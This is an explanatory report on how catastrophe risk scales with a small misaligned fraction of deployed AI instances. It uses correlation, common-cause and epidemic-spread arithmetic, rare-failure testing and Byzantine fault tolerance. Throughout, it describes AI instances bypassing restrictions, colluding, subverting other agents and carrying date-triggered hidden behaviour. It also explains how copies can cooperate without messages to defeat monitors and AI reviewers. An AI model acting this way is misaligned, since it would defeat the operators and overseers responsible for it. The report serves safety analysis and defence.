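# Risk from a small misaligned fraction within large populations of deployed AI instances

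## What a misaligned fraction of AI instances is

AI companies run thousands to millions of copies of a model at the same time. Each running copy, or instance, has its own task, information and permissions. The misaligned fraction is the share of instances that, at a given time, knowingly act against what their operators want. Even if a company finds that nearly all of its instances behave as they should, it still has to ask what the remaining few could do.

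The question is how the risk of catastrophe grows with the misaligned share of instances while that share is still small. Much depends on whether instances become misaligned separately or together, whether one can misalign others, whether they cooperate in ways nobody asked for, and how much access each one has. Mathematical theory can show what follows from an assumed failure rate and degree of dependence between instances. Controlled experiments can test whether real models fit those assumptions, but only in settings that researchers have built. Incidents and measurements show what deployed agents have done. The history of human insiders provides many cases of a few bad members among many trusted ones. Published risk judgements give the views of people who know the systems best.

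### Models, instances and agents

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Weights are data, so a company can copy them to as many machines as it can pay for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Instances don't each need their own copy of the weights, because one set of chips can serve many sessions from the same copy. Each instance is separate because it has its own context, which consists of the instructions, documents, messages and record of earlier steps that the model works from in that run.

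An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through the available tools, observes the result and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and services. An instance's access therefore depends on what surrounds the model, so the same weights may answer questions about opening hours in one deployment and edit a bank's production code in another.

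Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, and delegate work to them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents at the company that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that agents delegate dozens of tasks. Agents also have to pass permissions to their subagents. Reid and colleagues say a subagent should generally get only a subset of its parent's permissions, and they warn that agents tend to assume that a request from further up the chain of agents has approval.

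Instances with identical weights can behave differently. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A long task takes many thousands of draws, and an unusual one early on can change the rest of the run. Behavior also varies with context. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of an instruction and can lose track of a task as the context grows long. They distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. Good conduct can be unreliable in the same way. A model may behave well on every run a tester tries and badly on a few of the runs customers start the next day, even though its weights have not changed.

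### The scale of deployment

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how many agents the world's hardware could run. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li combined chip sales with an index of how well chips handle inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) and found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power can now run more agents.

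Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once. They started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of that memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted the memory into a number of chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once, defining an agent as one continuously running session. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting range as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Because agents can run around the clock, seven days a week, the range for the most capable models corresponds to the weekly hours of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

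If one instance in a million were misaligned, a population of that size would contain between 33 and 171 misaligned instances at any moment.

These figures are upper limits set by hardware, not counts of agents at work. Li and Bye say that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips and that demand may not keep up. Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, with usage valued at the prices outside developers pay.

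Instances in a large population may also have few connections to one another. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Most had several agents doing separate jobs. Coding was the exception, since commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. But agents that nobody meant to connect can still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. The consultations covered only some firms in a market that changes from month to month, so they give a rough picture. If this picture is right, most customers' agents have few direct connections to one another, and the densely connected agents are in software development, where agents can also usually run code.

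### Where a misaligned fraction comes from

One source of a misaligned fraction is a mixed population. A company may run several models at once, or several versions of one model that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on narrower material. If one version makes up 2% of the population and has picked up an unwanted goal, the misaligned fraction can reach 2% even if the other versions have no faults. An investigator who can tell the versions apart has a good chance of finding the cause.

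The misaligned fraction is harder to define when all the instances run the same weights and differ only in the situations they encounter. Most get tasks they can finish, but a few get a task that is impossible as stated, or a deadline they can meet only by bypassing a restriction, and some of those bypass it. The fraction then depends as much on how often such situations come up as on the model. The operator can raise it by assigning harder tasks, without changing the model.

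Chance can also produce a misaligned fraction. If the same instance is given the same task a thousand times, random sampling may lead it to take a forbidden action in three of the runs, with nothing beforehand to distinguish those three from the rest.

The last route is interference by outsiders, who may plant instructions in material that an agent will read or take over the account through which it works. Agents run by consumers are probably more exposed than those inside firms. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers can adopt broad, highly autonomous agents without approval from a risk or compliance department, and that these agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' services.

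When an instance is compromised from outside, it can be unclear whether it acts "knowingly", as the definition requires. An instance that mistakes a planted instruction for a genuine one has made an error, whereas one that recognises the instruction as illegitimate and follows it anyway belongs in the misaligned fraction, though the damage may be the same. Nobody has settled what language models know. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that one would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without making claims about the underlying process, and "knowingly" can be used the same way. An instance acts knowingly if its reasoning or conduct shows that it took the operator's wishes into account when choosing what to do, for example by citing a rule and then breaking it, or by hiding what it did.

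Plain errors, by contrast, serve no aim. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference. The chatbot passes the request on without a departure airport or cabin class, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. It books the contractor a business-class ticket from the wrong city, even though both agents were trying to do what the company wanted. Errors like this can spread and can be expensive, but they aren't aimed at the weakest control or deliberately hidden, so ordinary checking catches many of them.

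Misalignment proper divides mainly into persistent and context-dependent misalignment. A persistently misaligned model holds an unwanted goal across many contexts, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain situations, such as the impossible task, and goes away when they end. An observer who sees one instance in ten thousand misbehave cannot tell from that rate which kind is present. A rare situation might be provoking a rare response, or every instance might hold the same unwanted goal, with only one in ten thousand having had an opportunity worth taking so far. The misaligned fraction, which counts instances misbehaving at a given time, is equally small in both cases. In the second case, though, it could jump as soon as the opportunity became common, and an observer could not have predicted the jump from the earlier low rate.

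### Harm by one instance and harm by many

Catastrophe here means mass death, the breakdown of services that a whole population depends on, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. A leaked database or a wiped server falls well short of that, however much it costs the owner, but it could contribute to a catastrophe.

Some harms need only one misaligned instance. Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, has trialled agents that detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware, according to Reid and colleagues. An agent with that kind of authority could in principle cut off emergency calls across a region. For single-instance harm like this, the number of misaligned instances matters only because each extra one raises the chance that at least one has the permissions needed to cause the harm.

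Many-instance harm requires a minimum number of instances to be misaligned at the same time. The closest real example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports an estimate that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in contact with one another took part, though fewer might have been enough.

Operators can move a harm from one category to the other. Reid and colleagues recommend separation of duties, an old practice from human organisations in which no single actor can both start and approve a consequential action. If a second instance has to approve the change to the telephone network, one misaligned instance is no longer enough to cause the harm. But this protection depends on how much the two instances differ, because a second instance with the same weights and the same misleading file in its context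 may approve whatever the first one proposes.

### Separate failures, joint failures and collusion

Failures are independent if one instance failing doesn't change the probability that another will, and correlated if they tend to occur together. A common cause is a single thing that makes many instances fail at once. Deployed models share many possible common causes, including weights, standing instructions, files and software updates. Reid and colleagues argue that the comparison with a human workforce breaks down here, because employees have separate minds, whereas an operator who starts many instances from one specification may copy one flaw into all of them.

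The sources of a misaligned fraction differ in whether they make instances fail together. A bad fine-tuned version affects every instance that runs it. An unusual situation causes simultaneous failures if it reaches many susceptible instances at once, as does a planted instruction on a page that thousands of agents read. Random variation between runs also carries a shared risk. The random draws in one run do not affect those in another, but the odds behind them come from the weights, which all the instances share, so a company that underestimates the odds does so for its whole population.

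Subversion is one agent causing another to act against its operators, whether by message, shared file or persuasion. It allows the misaligned fraction to grow after deployment, even from a single instance. Collusion is agents cooperating in ways their operators did not want. It does not require subversion, since each of the agents may already have been misaligned.

Hammond and colleagues list collusion as one of three ways groups of agents fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the driving rules of different countries. One version learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of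 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to reach an outcome that would have left some better off and none worse off. As an example, they cite a test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion differs from the other two in that the agents succeed in cooperating, and their cooperation harms others. The classic case is firms that secretly fix prices. Economists call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not, but Hammond and colleagues expect this distinction to be less clear for AI agents. They also widen the usual definition, because price-fixing firms are rivals, whereas AI agents may have compatible interests from the start. Such agents collude if they are "jointly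 *misaligned*".

The first two failures reduce the risk from a misaligned fraction, because misaligned instances that cannot find each other, or that want different things, are less able to do harm that requires many instances. It is uncertain how far operators can count on this. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents, unlike people, can easily have exactly the same goal, and that systems derived from one underlying model may find it easier to reason about each other. But their two driving models came from the same base and still got in each other's way, because they had learned incompatible habits and had no chance to agree on one.

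Instances with the same weights might not need to communicate in order to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself can reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, so if it cooperates, it can expect the copy to cooperate too. Their choices can match without any communication because the shared weights are a common cause of both. This complicates oversight, since several AI safety proposals use one model to check or oppose another and rely on the two not cooperating. An operator who monitors the messages between two copies would catch an explicit agreement, but there would be no messages to catch if each copy had decided to cooperate on its own.

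## The arithmetic of rare failures, joint failures and spread

Copies that choose alike without communicating can also fail together, which changes the risk even when the average misaligned fraction stays the same. Suppose a company runs N = 10,000 instances, and each has a probability p = 0.001 of being misaligned on any given day. The expected number of misaligned instances, which is the average over many days, is Np = 10. Dependence between the instances doesn't change this number, because expected values add whether or not the instances are independent.

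### Independent failures and a common cause

The chance that at least one instance is misaligned does depend on how the failures are related. If they are independent, each instance behaves with probability 1 − p, and all N behave with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

For the company this chance is 99.995%, so it will have at least one misaligned instance almost every day. With only 100 instances the chance would be about 10%. When the expected number is one, the formula gives only about a 63% chance of a failure.

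Independence also keeps the number of misaligned instances close to its average. A day with ten is ordinary, a day with twenty is rare, and the chance of 100 or more at once is less than one in 10^62.

Now suppose that every failure has the same cause. On one day in a thousand, a faulty update makes all 10,000 instances misaligned, and on the other days none are. Each instance still has a 0.001 probability of being misaligned, and the expected number is still ten. But the chance of at least one misaligned instance falls from near certainty to 0.1%. The chance of at least 100 is also 0.1%, because if one instance fails, they all do.

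The common cause makes harm that one instance could do alone about a thousand times less likely on a given day. But harm that takes 100 instances, which would never have happened without it, can now be expected about once every three years. Because correlation makes the first kind of harm less likely and the second more likely, a company that knows only its misaligned fraction doesn't yet know which to worry about.

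### Partial correlation

Real instances probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two instances, r, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Once an operator has found one misaligned instance, the chance that any other instance is misaligned is p + r(1 − p). With r = 0.01, that is 1.1%, eleven times the usual rate of 0.1%.

The variance of the count measures how far it strays from its average. Each instance contributes p(1 − p), and each pair contributes a further r × p(1 − p) in each direction. There are N instances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, which gives

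variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3 when r = 0 and about 32 when r = 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 would be unnoticeable between two instances, but 10,000 instances form about 50 million pairs, and their small contributions to the variance add up. Bakbergenuly et al. (2016) study the same excess variation in trials that assign a treatment to whole groups of people, where members of a group tend to have similar results.

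Because a count can't fall below zero, an average of ten failures with a standard deviation of 32 means many days with few failures and some days with far more than ten. r alone does not determine how high the counts on those days are. In all four patterns below, each instance has p = 0.001 and the expected number of failures is ten.

| How the failures arise | r | At least 1 misaligned | At least 100 misaligned |
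| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each instance fails independently | 0 | 99.995% | practically never |
| All fail on 1 day in 100,000; otherwise they fail independently | 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.001% |
| On 1 day in 11, each instance has a 1.1% chance of failing; on other days none fail | 0.01 | 9% | 8% |
| All fail on 1 day in 1,000; on other days none fail | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two middle patterns have the same p and the same r, but the chance of 100 misaligned instances differs between them by a factor of several thousand. Experiments that measure how often two copies fail together can estimate r, but estimating how often a hundred fail together also requires counting larger groups that fail together.

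The pattern with mildly bad days also carries a far higher risk of reaching 100 misaligned instances than the one in which everything fails at once. It could arise if, every week or two, customers happened to send a batch of tasks that tempt the model to cut corners. The risk of reaching 100 cannot exceed 10%, because if 100 or more instances were misaligned on more than one day in ten, the daily average would exceed ten. It reaches 10% when a common cause misaligns exactly 100 instances on one day in ten and none are misaligned on other days. Total failure misaligns far more than 100 instances at once, so it must happen less often to give the same average. It is still the worst pattern for any harm that needs nearly all of them.

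### The common-cause share

Reliability engineers met this problem in nuclear plants, where a backup pump is of little use if whatever stops the first pump also stops the second. They usually model it with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits a component's failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β) of the total, and a common part, β, and assumes that every common-cause failure disables all the components at once.

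Consider an operator who requires two instances to approve a dangerous action. If each wrongly approves with probability 0.001 and they are independent, both do so one time in a million. If 5% of the wrong approvals have a common cause, the probability is about

(0.95 × 0.001)² + 0.05 × 0.001

or one in 20,000. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A third reviewer would make the first term negligible and leave the second where it was, so the operator would still be at one in 20,000. Adding more copies of the same reviewer soon stops helping.

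Engineers choose β by expert judgement, by checklist or from records of real failures. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, gives 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit and 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist by Humphreys gives values as high as 30%. They also report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist look somewhat arbitrary. These figures are for hardware, and there is reason to expect higher ones for copies of a model. A common-cause failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever makes several components vulnerable to the same cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors include shared design, software and procedures, and instances of one model normally have all three in common. The remedies are to remove root causes or to weaken the coupling,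 for instance by using a reviewer with different weights that reads different files.

Assuming that a common cause disables every component is often too pessimistic. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an alternative that treats common causes as shocks, each of which disables any given component with some probability. In their worked example, a system has three devices and is safe as long as one of them works. Each device fails by itself five times per million hours. Shocks arrive ten times per million hours, and each has a 20% chance of disabling any given device. Shocks therefore cause only two in seven device failures. But if the devices are tested for faults once a year, shocks account for about 94% of the probability that all three are down when the system needs them. An investigator who examined device failures one at a time would conclude that common causes were a minor problem.

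### Weighting instances by access

So far every instance has counted the same, but most can do little damage and a few can do a lot. Suppose one agent can change a company's production systems and could cause $5 million of damage, while 1,000 customer-service instances could cause $1,000 each. If all have the same p, the expected damage from the one agent is five times that from the 1,000 customer-service instances combined. For many kinds of harm, such as switching off a telephone network, the gap is wider because a thousand instances that can only read a help page cannot cause the harm at all.

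The risk of single-instance harm then depends on how many instances have the necessary access. If ten of the company's 10,000 instances have it, the chance that at least one of those ten is misaligned on a given day is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, compared with near certainty for all 10,000. Giving only one instance access would lower the chance to 0.1%. To get the same reduction through training, the company would have to make the model ten times less likely to misbehave, and it may not know how to do that.

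Instances with wide permissions may also be more likely to be misaligned, because they tend to get the long, difficult tasks, where context-dependent misalignment has the most chances to appear. If p were 0.01 for the ten privileged instances and stayed at 0.001 for the rest, the chance that at least one privileged instance is misaligned would rise from 1% to almost 10%. The misaligned fraction of the whole population would rise only from 0.1% to 0.101%. A company that samples its instances evenly would not detect that change, because most of its sample would be instances without wide permissions.

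### Spread from one agent to another

An instance that lacks a permission may still use it through an instance that has it. Engineers distinguish such chains, or cascades, from common-cause failures. Smith and Watson's definition, quoted by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes common-cause failures as "first-in-line" failures, whereas in a cascade one failure causes the next. A cascade can be interrupted between steps, but this doesn't help against a common cause that has already reached every instance.

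The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one subverted agent subverts. Start with s misaligned agents, the seed. They subvert sR others, who subvert sR² more, and so on. If R is below 1 the series shrinks at each step and its total is

s / (1 − R)

Ten misaligned agents grow to 20 if R is 0.5 and to 100 if R is 0.9. So even spread that always dies out can raise the company's average from ten to the threshold of 100.

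If R is above 1, the chain can grow until it runs short of agents to subvert. Epidemiologists have an equation for where it stops. Let z be the share of the population that ends up subverted. Each subverted agent makes R attempts on average that would turn an agent not already turned, and it makes them at random across the population, so the average agent faces Rz of them. If the attempts fall at random, an agent faces none with probability exp(−Rz), and the agents that face none are the ones that escape. Hence

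z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

The solution is about 18% of the population for R = 1.1, 58% for R = 1.5, 80% for R = 2 and 94% for R = 3.

The size of the seed does not appear in this equation, provided that the seed is a small part of the population, but it does affect whether the chain gets started. A single subverted agent may subvert no others, and under the same assumptions the chance that its chain dies out early is 1 − z. With R = 2, that chance is about 20% for a seed of one agent and about one in eight million for a seed of ten. With R = 1.1, it is 82% for one agent and 14% for ten.

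Spread makes independent failures much less reassuring. Without spread, independence makes 100 simultaneous failures practically impossible, but it also makes it almost certain that a few instances are misaligned on any given day. If R is above 1, those few are enough to start the spread. The company with 10,000 independent instances has about ten misaligned instances every day, while the company with one common cause has none on 999 days in a thousand.

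R is roughly the number of agents a subverted agent reaches multiplied by the chance of subverting each one. An agent that reaches 40 others and subverts 5% of them has R = 2. If the operator limits it to 15 contacts, R falls to 0.75 and the spread dies out, with no change to the model. Reid and colleagues found few connections between agents in most deployments, so R is probably low there. It is probably higher among coding agents. The measured rates of spread come from experiments and depend heavily on the set-up.

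### What the formulas assume

The equation for z assumes that any agent can reach any other, that all are equally easy to subvert, that a subverted agent stays subverted and that nobody intervenes. Real networks have hubs, such as an agent that hands out work to dozens of others, and a subverted hub can subvert far more agents than an average agent can. Operators do intervene, though agents can send messages faster than people can read them.

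Because copies of a model share the same weights, a message may well persuade either all of them or none. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of working on this model, in which case R is 5, and otherwise R is 0. The average R is 0.5, so the formula for small outbreaks predicts that ten seeds will grow to 20. Instead, nine times in ten the message would not spread, and one time in ten it would persuade 99% of the population. Averaging R over many different messages would hide these two outcomes.

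The formulas for counts assume that an instance is either misaligned or not, and that p stays the same from day to day. The second assumption fails for a persistently misaligned model that is waiting for an opportunity. Harm also rarely has a sharp threshold. A hundred uncoordinated instances pursuing different aims may do less harm than five that work together, so the count gives at most the number of instances that could contribute to many-instance harm.

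### What clean tests can rule out

To apply this arithmetic, a company needs an estimate of the failure rate p, preferably before anything goes wrong. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, the company can therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean tests, the company can be fairly confident that p is below 0.001. That still allows an average of up to ten misaligned instances a day among 10,000. To lower that bound to one, the company needs 30,000 clean tests, three for each running instance. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million. The true rate may be near 3/n, far below it, or zero, and clean tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

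The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A common cause of failure violates independence. If a faulty update arrives on one day in a thousand, 3,000 tests in one afternoon count as a single test of that cause, because they all fall on the same day. The company would need 3,000 clean days, more than eight years, to bound its daily probability at 0.001. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every instance would encounter that trigger at the same moment, and earlier tests would miss it unless the tester faked the date.

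### Forecasting from the worst queries

Testers can get more out of a clean record if they look at how close each test came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked out a way to do this, mostly at Anthropic. They begin with what they call the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 passes most single tests, but its elicitation probability is 1%. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

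1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the formula for independent failures again, with a different p for each query.

Much of this risk comes from the few worst queries, and a small test may not contain any as bad as those that turn up in a large deployment. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst queries in the test. They convert each query's elicitation probability, p, into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives grounds to expect that, at high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In a test of 1,000 queries, those ten scores show how the probabilities climb from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%, and the extended line gives an estimate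 for the one-in-100,000 query.

They first tried it on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the errors that would lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

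A second experiment is closer to misalignment. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, on questions where no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half. Those are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. A model's quiz answers may also be a poor guide to its behavior during a long task with real tools.

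Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that deployment brings the same kinds of queries as the test. That assumption looks fragile. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful requests without trying to trick anyone, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The forecasts also concern only the chance of at least one bad output. Their product formula treats outputs as independent once the queries are fixed, so it doesn't help estimate how often a hundred instances would fail at once.

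Elicitation probabilities are hard to measure because a tester may need thousands of answers to see one bad one. Angell and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its single most likely response, and to 74% when they drew 10,000 responses to each. To reduce the number of samples needed, they used importance sampling. They shifted the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more readily, collected harmful answers from this altered version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An answer that the altered version is a thousand times as likely to give counts for a thousandth. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They tested the method only on small models answering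 single messages, and it depends on a second model to recognise harm, which would fail against an agent capable of hiding the damage.

### Estimating tail risk from a model's internals

All sampling methods depend on observing the bad behaviour, even if only in an altered model. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the risk without having to observe it. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the problem as estimating the probability that a model, given inputs from a specified range, produces an output that a detector flags as catastrophic. A red team, people who search for inputs that make a model misbehave, may never find one if such inputs are rare enough. The search is even harder if the model is deceptive and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. But such a model will occasionally misjudge whether it is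 being tested, so its probability of catastrophe should be higher than an honest model's, and an accurate enough estimate would reveal the difference.

The proposed estimator follows probabilities through the network, which processes its input in layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. It describes the whole spread of values that the first layer might take, for example as a bell curve in many dimensions, rather than running particular inputs. It then works out the approximate spread at each later layer until it reaches the detector's output. The center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what this could gain with a detector that fires only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to estimate that probability, but estimating the three conditions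 separately takes about three million.

This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single cause produced all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimator would make the same mistake as an operator who multiplies the error rates of two identical reviewers. The center answers that the estimator must work from an explanation of the network's structure, which would include such dependencies. It expects these explanations to be as large as the network and possibly as hard for a human to read, so an algorithm would have to use them.

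Results on language models are modest so far. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small models would produce a particular rare word fragment. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same task for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In that range, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous error for a safety test. Their method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies the probabilities. It was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. An older method that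 tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

The center has had more success with untrained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it reports an algorithm for simple networks with random weights that sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The algorithm also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30% of the true value, even when they were 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. It relies on the weights being random, though. Training adds structure to the weights, and the center is still looking for a way to track that structure.

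## Theory of how many faulty members a group can tolerate

If tests cannot show that a single instance is safe enough to trust, an operator can have several instances decide together and rely on the good ones to outvote the bad. Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied how many bad members such a group can tolerate. The worst failure they consider is a Byzantine fault, in which a member may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different members. A misaligned instance could do that, so people who build groups of AI agents have adopted the theory.

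### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease introduced the name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In the problem, generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The generals represent computers, and the order represents any value that one computer sends to the others, such as a radar reading.

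Three generals cannot do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which, because he sees the same two messages in both cases. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant has to attack, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat, whatever the first lieutenant reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

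A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three versions he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each hold two true versions and a false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay honestly, so they hold the same three versions and make the same choice, retreating if there is no majority.

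In general, a group of n members can tolerate f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

The proof for larger groups reduces to the case of three. If nine generals could tolerate three traitors, then three generals could each simulate three of the nine and tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound holds even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another. Their algorithm for achieving the bound takes f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f traitors, and with seven generals and two traitors the last round alone takes 120 messages.

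### Signed messages and plain votes

The three-general argument depends on the second lieutenant being able to misreport the commander's order. He can't do that if every general signs his messages and nobody can forge a signature. He can show a "retreat" order only if the commander signed one, and then both lieutenants know the commander is the traitor and can fall back on the same default. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree on what the commander ordered however many traitors there are.

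The loyal members may still agree on a bad order, because a signature shows who sent a message, not whether the order is good. If the group decides by majority, the loyal members must also outnumber the f traitors, which takes at least 2f + 1 members in total. Lamport gives that figure for signed messages in his note on an earlier paper, Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). He writes that before that paper, people generally assumed three computers could tolerate one fault.

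A plain vote on answers also needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, even without signatures, if a trusted program collects and counts the answers. Members then cannot tell different colleagues different things, and f + 1 right answers outvote f wrong ones. A group of five AI reviewers can therefore tolerate two bad members, whereas reviewers who must agree among themselves by unsigned messages need a group of seven. But if the counter is itself an AI instance, one misaligned instance in that position can corrupt the result.

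*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business agents more reliable, justifies 2f + 1 differently, by assuming that model errors are incorrect but not adversarial. That assumption may be reasonable for arithmetic slips, but it leaves out misaligned instances.

### Faults that exceed the limit

Anyone who applies these results to AI agents assumes that the number of faults stays within a known limit, that members do not fail together, that they all work on the same question, and that somebody can tell correct behaviour from faulty behaviour.

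The first two are closely linked. The theorem doesn't require faults to be independent, and He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that Byzantine members may collude as much as they like. But the theorem does require that there be no more than f of them. An operator usually justifies assuming this limit holds by arguing from a failure rate, and that argument depends heavily on independence.

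Seven agents can tolerate two faults. If each fails independently on 1% of decisions, the chance that three or more fail on the same decision is about 3 in 100,000. Now let a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that makes all seven fail together (the beta factor of the previous section, set at 0.1). Each agent still fails 1% of the time, but all seven now fail together on one decision in 1,000, and the group's failure rate rises about thirtyfold. Larger groups of the same agents do no better:

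| Agents | Faults tolerated | Chance of exceeding the limit, independent failures | Same, with a tenth of failures from a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 6 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 1,000 |

He and Yu prove a general version of this. If a hidden event makes every copy of a model approve the same harmful action, and there are enough copies to carry the vote, the chance of a harmful approval is at least the chance of that event, no matter how many more copies are added.

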